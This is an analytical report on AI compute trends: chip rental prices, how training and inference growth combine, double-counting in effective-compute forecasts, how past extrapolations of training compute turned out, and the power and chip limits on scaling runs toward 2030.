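Long contracts usually cost less per hour than short ones, so the rise from 2025 isn't as large as it looks. The fall from $3.28 to $2.74 may not be real, because the two figures may come from different indexes. Still, an H100 should get cheaper to rent as better chips arrive. If price-performance improved by 1.35× a year, its rent would normally fall by about a quarter each year.

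Newer chips also cost less per unit of computing power. In September, a B200 cost $6.75 an hour, or $2.67 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 cost $3.28. Customers apparently paid extra for old chips because they couldn't get enough new ones. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on October 1, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

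Token prices, by contrast, were still falling in Zhu's indexes for 2025 and 2026. The indexes average across the market and over many months, so they could hide a price rise for the largest models in the second half of 2026.

Better software and smaller models may have offset much of the higher cost of chips. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Google cut the cost of answers in its AI Mode search to the lowest level since launch, according to Pichai. Providers can also ration use without raising prices, or absorb the extra cost. Anthropic did both, by limiting usage and paying for expensive short-term compute.

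## How growth in training and in tokens combine over ten years

A laboratory trains new models and serves existing ones from the same supply of computing power. Even though the supply is shared, forecasters often multiply growth in training by growth in inference, which gives enormous numbers over a decade. Multiplying the two is valid for only some questions.

| Calculation | What the result measures | Example of yearly growth |
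|---|---|---|
| Training compute + inference compute | The total computation a laboratory needs | Both grow 5×, so the total grows 5× |
| Model size × tokens per task | The computation for one task | Size grows 2.2× and tokens 5×, so compute per task grows 11× |
| Training compute × algorithmic efficiency | The compute that older methods would need for the same result, called effective compute | Compute grows 5× and efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 15× |

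These results measure different things. A laboratory whose effective compute grows 15× pays for only five times as much actual computation. Sums also grow more slowly than products. If training and inference start equal and grow 4× and 10×, their total grows 7×, while multiplying the two rates would give a meaningless 40×.

### Computation per task

In December 2025, Ord estimated that models' parameter counts had grown 4,000-fold in seven years and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Each token takes computation in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute per task grew

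4,000 × 100,000 = 400 million-fold

or about 17× a year. Model size contributed 3.3× a year and tokens 5.2×. This is before any gains in efficiency, which Ord calls "massive".

Compute per task probably grew less than this. Ord doesn't name the models he compared, but if the first was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the last had 6 trillion. A model that large is almost certainly a mixture of experts. If only 3% of its parameters were active for each token, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compute per task grew about 12 million-fold, or 10× a year.

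The tasks also became much larger. Ord notes that GPT-2 could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, while the latest models could do tasks that take a few hours. If those times are three seconds and three hours, task length grew 3,600-fold, and tokens per minute of human work grew only 28-fold in seven years, or 1.6× a year. Greenblatt distinguishes larger tasks from more spending on the same work, and larger tasks seem to explain most of the growth in tokens.

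Projecting compute per task requires knowing how model size grows with training compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, model size grows as the square root of training compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives a similar result whenever extra parameters and extra data reduce a model's error at similar rates. If training compute grows 5× a year, model size then grows 2.2× a year. If tokens per task also grow 5× a year, close to Ord's historical rate, compute per task grows 11.2× a year and is 31 billion times as high after ten years.

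The next table adds slower cases. A rate of 2.5× a year matches recent growth in chip sales, and a doubling of tokens per task is close to the lower bound implied by Zhu's price data.

| Case | Training compute | Model size | Tokens per task | Compute per task | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5× | 2.2× | 5× | 11.2× | 31 billion-fold |
| Middle | 4× | 2× | 3× | 6× | 60 million-fold |
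| Slow | 2.5× | 1.6× | 2× | 3.2× | 100,000-fold |

Inference compute is less closely tied to the square root of training compute than it used to be. According to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the model's training compute. For GPT-3, the square root is 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and generating one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. For V4-Pro, the square root is about 32 times the compute for one token, because V4-Pro has fewer active parameters than GPT-3 despite its much larger training run.

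MIRI compared the sizes of many models with the sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for their training compute. It found that the ratio of actual to recommended size falls each year to 0.58 times its previous value. If training compute grows 5× a year and this trend continues, model size grows only 1.3× a year. In the fast case, compute per task then grows 6.5× a year, or 130 million-fold in a decade.

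Models can't keep shrinking relative to the recommended size for ten years, because they would end up at 0.4% of it. MIRI cites an estimate that the minimum practical size is about 30% of the recommended size. Another study trained models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, which corresponds to about 4.5% of the recommended size, without harming their accuracy. Models that started at the recommended size would reach 30% after roughly two years and 4.5% after roughly six. V4-Pro is already at about 17%, counting active parameters. Once models reach the limit, their size would have to grow with the square root of training compute again.

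Long contexts could have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the time GPT-5.6 takes to start answering grows with the square of the context length, while for the Claude 5 models it grows almost in proportion. If computation follows the same pattern, a fivefold increase in context could require much more than five times the computation in some models.

### From computation to cost

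Cheaper hardware reduces the cost of every operation, so the projections must be divided by growth in price-performance, taken here as 1.35× a year. Algorithmic progress is harder to account for. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al.) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score to about a third each year. The table shows how much the cost of a task would change with and without that gain.

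| Case | Compute per task | Cost, with cheaper hardware | Cost, with better algorithms too | Last column after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 11.2× | 8.3× | 2.8× | 26,000 times higher |
| Middle | 6× | 4.4× | 1.5× | 51 times higher |
| Slow | 3.2× | 2.3× | 0.8× | 12 times lower |

In the slow case, the cost of a task falls only if algorithms improve fast enough. If they improve 1.5× a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range for science questions, the cost would rise about 86-fold in ten years.

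Dividing by 3 is right for a customer who is satisfied with the same score. But frontier developers mostly use better algorithms to get a better score, and the customer still pays to run the full model for every token. The cost adjusted only for cheaper hardware is therefore a better guide for the best models. It rises 8.3× a year in the fast case and 4.4× in the middle case, both within the 3× to 18× range that Gundlach and colleagues measured for frontier models.

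Developers reduce the cost of reaching a given score partly by training smaller models on more data. A projection that uses 1.3× growth in model size, instead of 2.2×, already includes some of that saving, so dividing the result by the full factor of 3 would count that part twice and exaggerate the fall in cost.

### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new method needs a third of the training compute to reach the same performance as an old one, it triples the effective compute of any training run. Effective compute is useful for comparing models' abilities but doesn't measure chips, electricity or money.

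In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply 4.5× yearly growth in training compute by 3× for better training algorithms to get 13.5×, which they describe as "over 10×". They then multiply by another 3×, an informal estimate from Anthropic, for post-training improvements such as tool use and better reasoning. They conclude that model abilities improve as if training compute were growing over 30× a year.

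They don't extend these rates for ten years. Their main scenario assumes that power and other limits allow only another 10,000-fold increase in training compute. They also consider a scenario in which AI systems speed up research on AI software.

| Yearly growth | Current rate | Next decade, without AI speeding up software | Next decade, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
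| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 2× | 8× |
| Inference compute | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | at least 25× | at least 12× | at least 50× |
| Ten-year growth in AI research effort | | at least 10¹¹ | at least 10¹⁷ |

"AI research effort" is the amount of research that all AI systems together could do. To estimate it, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a tenfold increase in effective training compute lets developers run an equally capable AI researcher with a tenth of the inference compute. If developers also had 2.5 times as much inference compute, they could run 25 times as many of these AI researchers.

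This figure is probably too high because it counts hardware progress twice. Part of the evidence for the tenfold gain is that the price of a token from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in under three years. Cheaper chips contributed to that fall, and better chips also contribute to the 2.5× growth in inference compute. Using only the threefold algorithmic gain from *The Price of Progress* gives 3 × 2.5, or 7.5× a year.

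A footnote in the paper leads to a similar number. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, halving the computation per token takes four times as much effective training compute. A tenfold increase in effective training compute therefore cuts the computation per token by a factor of only 3.2, and AI research effort grows 7.9× a year. Over a decade, total growth is 100,000 times smaller than at 25× a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite board-game experiments in which ten times more training replaced about 15 times more computation during play. Those experiments support their higher figure, but the evidence from language models seems more relevant.

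### How reliable the factors are

The 4.5× figure for physical compute is close to the long-run trend, though the largest known run has grown much more slowly since the middle of 2025. The rate of algorithmic progress is far less certain. In Epoch AI's review, published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Epoch AI's own best guess is about 10× a year for all of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Compounded over ten years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 100 trillion.

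The studies disagree partly because they compare different models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the models that reach an existing level of ability with the least training compute. These models can learn from stronger ones, so 60× may describe how fast followers catch up rather than how fast the leaders improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes models trained to imitate others and gets central estimates of 4× to 8×, though some of its intervals run from 1× to 10×.

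Better data may explain much of the measured progress. If efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that differences in design could explain a gain that large, and points to the shift from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text.

Epoch AI's 10× includes post-training. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 3× for algorithms and a separate 3× for post-training, so a forecaster who replaced only the first 3× with Epoch AI's 10× would count post-training twice.

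### Whether the factors are independent

Multiplying efficiency gains assumes that each gain is the same size with or without the others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by changing one component of a small language model at a time and measuring how much computation it needed to reach the same error. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. Multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7×, but the combined gain was only 7.9×.

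Gundlach and colleagues also found that some gains depend on training compute. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, they account for a total gain of 3,360×. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore come from a few older ones whose benefit grows with compute.

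The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact share is unreliable. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent progress can't explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that progress is the same at every scale because there was too little data to test the alternative in detail.

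Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters most if growth in compute slows down. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main scenario keeps the historical ratio between the two, so each tenfold increase in compute brings a 5.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. A 10,000-fold increase in compute then brings an 835-fold gain in efficiency, and effective compute grows about 8 million-fold (they round this to ten million). If algorithms kept improving 3× a year regardless of compute, effective compute would grow 590 million-fold over the decade. They add in a footnote that the inputs complement each other, so large gains in only one can't simply replace gains in the others.

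### How reinforcement learning gets counted more than once

Reinforcement learning (RL) can enter a forecast in three places. Its operations are part of training compute, the better scores it produces count as an algorithmic or post-training gain, and the longer answers it encourages appear as growth in tokens per task.

In the Claude models that Epoch AI studied, reasoning gave a roughly tenfold gain, and about half of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from thinking for longer. A forecaster who includes the full gain in an estimate of effective compute and then multiplies by growth in tokens counts the longer thinking twice.

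The overlap can be large. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* separates the effect of RL training from that of longer reasoning on MATH level 5, a set of competition problems. With answers of the same length, RL raised the score by 6 percentage points. Allowing reasoning up to 30 times as long added 28 points, so 82% of the improvement came from extra computation on every answer.

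A forecaster can avoid the problem by measuring the gain from RL at a fixed number of tokens and adding the effect of longer answers separately. A forecaster who is totaling physical compute should count RL as training and the answers users receive as inference, and should not multiply the total by any efficiency gain.

### How far inference can replace training

Longer reasoning can partly make up for a smaller training run. Epoch AI studied this tradeoff before the first reasoning models came out, using methods such as generating many answers and picking the best. The gains depend heavily on the task.

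| Type of task | Extra computation per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10× to 100× | about 10× |
| Tasks with steps or easier parts | 100× to 1,000× | about 100× |
| Tasks with cheap checking, such as code with tests or formal proofs | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× |

The trade also works in reverse. Developers can cut the computation per answer about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute.

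MIRI's more recent data on reasoning models fit these ranges. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a 14-fold difference is 1.2. The difference in computation could be smaller than the difference in tokens. If the models trained with less compute had √10 times fewer parameters, each of their tokens would take 3.2 times less computation, and they would need only about 4.5 times as much computation per answer to match the other models.

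Extra tokens can't make up for less training indefinitely. MIRI found that scores level off as tokens increase in every period it studied, although newer models can generally use more tokens before that happens. Epoch AI expects that combining several methods can save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other. If token use grew fivefold a year, it would pass 1,000 times its starting level in just over four years. After that, most of the extra tokens would have to go to larger tasks, since they could no longer make up for less training.

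Within these limits, increases in training and inference compute do multiply each other's effect on output. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, a laboratory uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ for inference. It can double its output by adding another 10²⁶ FLOP to inference, which runs twice as many copies, or to training, which makes the model more efficient. If it did both, its total compute would double and its output would quadruple. Multiplying training growth by inference growth can therefore make sense as a measure of output, but the laboratory's costs still depend on the sum of training and inference compute.

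### What a shared budget allows

The same trade-off suggests how a laboratory should divide its compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training lets it use a tenth of the inference for the same performance, it can switch to 10 units of each and cut the total from 101 to 20.

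More generally, suppose that β orders of magnitude more training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute. The cheapest split then gives training a share of α ÷ (α + β). Training gets half if α and β are equal, and a third if saving 10× on inference takes 100× more training. The best split therefore doesn't change much with the ratio of α to β, and OpenAI's roughly even division between R&D and inference in 2025 is close to it.

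If the exchange rate between training and inference compute stays the same, each grows only as fast as the total. A laboratory whose compute grows 4× a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, can't keep increasing both training and inference compute 5× a year. After one year it would need 25% more compute than it had, and after five years about three times as much as it had.

A single training run has more room to grow than training as a whole. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If R&D compute grew 4× a year, final runs that started at OpenAI's share could grow 5× a year for about ten years before they used all of it. If it grew only 2.5× a year, they would use all of it in a little over three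 years. In practice the limit would come sooner, because a laboratory also needs compute for the experiments required to develop a new model.

A laboratory has to divide its inference compute among all its users. In the fast case, compute per task grows 11.2× a year. If the laboratory's total inference compute grows 4× a year and the number of these tasks stays the same, their share of the total grows 2.8× a year. Tasks that use 1% of inference compute today would then need all of it in about four and a half years, or sooner if demand for them grew.

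Total compute also limits how many tokens a laboratory can serve. If it grows 4× a year and model size follows the square-root rule, models double in size each year. Each token then takes twice as much computation, so the number of tokens can only double each year, and this increase has to cover both longer tasks and more users. If models keep shrinking relative to the recommended size at the rate MIRI found, they grow only about 1.2× a year, and the number of tokens can grow about 3.4×. Both rates of token growth are well below the roughly tenfold yearly growth in token demand that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026.

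## How earlier extrapolations of compute turned out

Compounding a yearly growth rate over ten years assumes the rate will last. Forecasters have made this assumption about training compute since at least 2018, so we can compare their extrapolations with the models developers later built.

### OpenAI's trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. The first is AlexNet, an image classifier trained in less than a week on two graphics cards, and the last are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which play board games. Over that time, the compute in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. That is 11.5× a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

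OpenAI chose fairly well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. It aimed for each estimate to be within a factor of two or three of the true figure. It thought growth could continue for several more years, since the largest runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars and companies had many more chips for inference that they could switch to training. But it warned that no one could tell from past trends how long the growth would last.

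Two early replies, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) and Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, were more sceptical. *On AI and Compute* summarises both as arguing that the pace was unsustainable. Garfinkel added that the data could be a reason to expect less from AI, because recent progress had needed such an enormous increase in compute.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) worked out what the trend implied for later years, in petaFLOPS-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). For May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the trend implied a model trained with 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, but GPT-3 used 3,640. For the end of 2021 it implied just over a million, but the largest model that Epoch AI lists for that year, Google's FLAN 137B, used about 23,000. No model passed a million until February 2025, when Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶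 FLOP in Epoch AI's data.

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, had already noticed that the trend had broken. The compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled in the three years since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. Yet Lohn and Musser wrote that the old doubling time had held more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

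The disagreement arises because AlphaGo Zero was far above the line fitted through all 15 systems, at about 1,600 petaFLOPS-days by OpenAI's figures. Starting from AlphaGo Zero and doubling every 3.4 months gives about 950,000 petaFLOPS-days for May 2020, almost 50 times what the fitted line implied. GPT-3 was only about eight months behind the fitted line but barely larger than the previous record.

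The estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute is also in doubt, since Epoch AI's current estimate is about 200 times lower than OpenAI's. If the lower estimate is right, a Google translation model held the record for training compute at the end of 2017, and the record had grown about 6× a year since AlexNet instead of about 11×.

### Dividing the record into eras

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952. They found training compute growing much more slowly than OpenAI had, and fitted separate trend lines to different eras and sizes of model.

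| Era | Models fitted | Doubling time | Yearly growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× | 1.3× to 1.6× |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | 2.5× to 6.9× |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | 1.6× to 2.9× |

The large-scale models came from big companies and used roughly 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye and then found a statistical cut-off that selected the same models. Loosening the cut-off to include 32 models instead of 20 lengthened the doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 to 11.6 months. Starting the deep-learning era in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changed the result either.

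Splitting the deep-learning era in two had a larger effect. Across all models, compute grew 9.5× a year between AlexNet and AlphaZero and 6.3× a year from AlphaZero to early 2022. A single line through both periods gives only 4.3× a year, because the second period's line starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well below the 10²¹ where the first ends. Fitting a line only to the years since the latest break can therefore give a rate that the field didn't sustain across the break.

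Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a line to the models that set a record for compute. From 2016 to 2022, the record doubled every 7.5 months if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded. Including them lengthens the doubling time, which the paper gives as both 8.5 months and a year. The two systems made this line flatter because they were near its start, whereas AlphaGo Zero had made the line on OpenAI's earlier chart steeper because it was near the end.

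The next table extends both studies' trends to three later models. The last two columns start from Sevilla and colleagues' fitted value for large-scale models in February 2022, 8 × 10²³ FLOP. One uses their growth rate for large-scale models and the other uses their growth rate for regular-scale models.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | OpenAI's 2018 trend | Growth at 2.3× a year | Growth at 4.3× a year |
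|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |

OpenAI's trend overestimates Astra's training compute by a factor of about 9,000. A run that large would have taken about 17 years on all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Extrapolating the large-scale rate underestimates Astra's compute by a factor of about 25, partly because the fitted line runs through the middle of the large-scale models, and the record in early 2022 was already 2.5 times above that line.

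The rate for regular-scale models gives the best forecast for Astra, although Sevilla and colleagues measured slower growth among the largest models. They warned that this slower growth might be noise, because their data included few large models. They also suggested possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets and large models that companies hadn't disclosed. Growth then sped up again, which is a reason not to conclude too much from the slow growth of the known record since early 2025.

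### The forecast that the trend would become too expensive

In a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser argued that OpenAI's trend would soon end because of cost, chip supply and engineering.

A petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 at Google's advertised prices, so the model that the trend implied for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By October 2024, a single model would have cost a larger share of the economy than a year of the Apollo programme did. By June 2026, it would have cost more than the United States produces in a year. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, that would have delayed this last point only until May 2027.

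They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. By December 2025, a training run that kept to the trend would have needed all of them for three years. The chip estimate was probably far too high, as they acknowledged. It implied that Nvidia sold about 7 million data-centre chips a quarter, while Epoch AI's later estimates come to about a million a quarter in 2024 and 2025. But when compute doubles every 3.4 months, even a tenfold error moves the December 2025 date by less than a year.

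The engineering problem was that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. A single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, took up 280 GPUs, which constantly had to exchange results. Lohn and Musser thought this traffic was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could spread training over many more chips.

They were right that the trend couldn't last and that growth would slow rather than stop suddenly. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described compute for the largest models as growing more slowly since the start of the 2020s. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, on one model. At 2025 rental prices, the computation estimated for Astra would cost about $0.9 billion.

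The engineering obstacle turned out to be much less serious. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips, according to Transformer. For GPT-4.5 it had to combine several clusters, its chief system architect said in a discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra.

Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. Algorithms did improve, but the compute used in the largest known training run still grew about 470-fold between September 2021 and September 2026, or 3.4× a year. Companies also spent more than the paper's historical comparisons might suggest. The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, cost $3.5 billion in total, while Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI.

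Some of their estimates for individual models were close. They calculated that a GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 used about half that compute. They also described a 100-trillion-parameter model that would take 83,000 GPUs a year to train and cost over $2 billion. Training it would use about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI thinks cost around $500 million.

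Their argument ruled out growth of 11.5× a year but didn't establish what rate would replace it. Growth of 2× a year and 5× a year both fit the limits they described, and after five years the resulting amounts of compute would differ by a factor of almost 100.

### The hundredfold rule for GPT models

People also often extrapolate by assuming that each numbered GPT model uses about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. The early models fit this rule fairly well.

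| Model | Estimated FLOP | Growth since previous number | Months since previous number | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | | | |
| GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 106× | 8.5 | about 720× |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 163× | 15.5 | 52× |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68× | 33.5 | 4.5× |
| GPT-5 | less than GPT-4.5 | probably under 10× | 29 | probably under 2.6× |

Growth per generation stayed near 100× because OpenAI took about twice as long to produce each new model as the one before. Growth per year fell steeply. Even while the rule held, nobody could use it to predict when a model of a given size would arrive.

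With 100 times the training compute of GPT-4, GPT-5 would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute growing 5× a year takes 2.9 years to increase that much, so such a model would have been due around the start of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after finding that it could improve performance more cheaply with more reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Josh You told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would be unrealistic because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, since that requires about fivefold growth a year.

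The names are also unreliable. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If OpenAI had released it under that name, the step from GPT-4 would have been about 10×, far short of the rule's 100×. Astra, the first GPT-6 model, used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, while two steps under the rule would have required 10,000 times as much. If compute grew 5× a year from GPT-4, the largest runs wouldn't reach that level until about the end of 2028.

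### How much a fitted line can tell us

Fitting a line to many models can give a narrow interval for the growth rate. Epoch AI's fit to 428 notable models gives 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. But this calculation treats every model as independent evidence, and some aren't. Google built U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva from PaLM, and all four are in the data. The estimates can also depend on one another. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, using a relationship fitted to other models.

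If the 428 models contained only as much information as 107 independent ones, the interval would be twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.9× to 5.7× a year. The frontier has far fewer models. One of Sevilla and colleagues' fits to record-setting models used only seven, and its 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 37× a year. They caution against fitting lines to records at all, since a few unusual projects can dominate the result.

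Choosing the models with the largest estimated compute also favours overestimates. Suppose five models used exactly the same compute and each estimate had a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3. The highest estimate would typically be about 2.2 times too high. If the margin were a factor of 10 instead, the highest would be about 5 times too high. Estimates have become less certain as laboratories disclose less, which can inflate the apparent growth rate. If the margin widened from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 over six years, true growth of 4.4× a year would look like about 5×.

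A trend can change even when past data fit it closely. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, a straight line explains 95% of the variation in the logarithm of compute for the seven large-scale models from late 2015 to the end of 2017. Their compute grew 16× a year (95% interval 11× to 52×). For the large-scale models of the next four years, growth was 2.6× a year (1.8× to 4.7×), so the two intervals don't overlap. The first interval correctly described the uncertainty in fitting a single line to seven points, but it didn't include the possibility that growth might later slow or speed up.

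Reasoning tokens are harder to extrapolate than training compute because the data cover only 27 months, from September 2024 to December 2026. Suppose different choices of models and tasks leave the growth over that period uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. Extending the same yearly rate for ten years would increase the uncertainty to a factor of about 130. With the six and a half years of data on frontier language models, a threefold uncertainty would grow only to about fivefold.

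### Ten years at an uncertain rate

Even if the trend in training compute never changes and only its exact rate is uncertain, compounding turns Epoch AI's seemingly narrow interval for frontier language models, 4× to 6× a year, into a wider range of projected compute.

| Years | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 | 216 | 3.4 |
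| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 | 7,776 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 9.8 million | 60 million | 58 |

The date when compute will reach a given level is less uncertain than the level it will reach by a given date. If compute grew 5× a year for ten years, it would reach a level that would take 9.0 years at 6× a year and 11.6 years at 4× a year.

Growth over past ten-year periods provides another check. For each year, the next table compares the largest training run in Epoch AI's data at the end of September with the largest run ten years later. The figure for Astra comes from Our World in Data.

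| Decade | Largest run at start (FLOP) | Largest run at end (FLOP) | Total growth | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.7 million-fold | 4.7× |
| 2011 to 2021 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 37 million-fold | 5.7× |
| 2012 to 2022 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 million-fold | 4.6× |
| 2013 to 2023 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 million-fold | 4.9× |
| 2014 to 2024 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 890,000-fold | 3.9× |
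| 2015 to 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 million-fold | 4.2× |
| 2016 to 2026 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 140,000-fold | 3.3× |

Million-fold growth in ten years is therefore not unusual for the largest training runs. But the ten-year totals differ by a factor of about 260, much more than the factor of 58 between growth of 4× and 6× a year compounded over ten years. The seven decades overlap, so they are not independent tests, and the last row depends on the uncertain estimate for Astra.

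Growth was slowest in the three latest decades, which also started from larger runs. Even the run at the start of the last row, for Google's translation model, was small by today's standards. OpenAI's estimate for it assumes 96 GPUs, about a thousandth of the number used for Astra.

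## Physical and financial limits on another decade of growth

The largest training runs of 2016 were so small that developers could scale them up for years without straining the world's supply of electricity, chips or money. The next decade starts from far larger runs. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that developers could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

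That figure assumes six years of fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest run known at the time. Counting from the month of publication, the same growth rate implies about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, close to the 9.4 × 10²⁶ estimated for GPT-6 Astra. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow 213-fold from Astra's level in 4.3 years, or about 3.5× a year. This is slower than the long-run trend of 5× a year but twice as fast as the known record has grown since Grok 4.

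Epoch AI worked out how large a run each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
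| Latency (unavoidable delays) | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second.

### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving roughly 200 times the power of Llama's run, or 6 GW.

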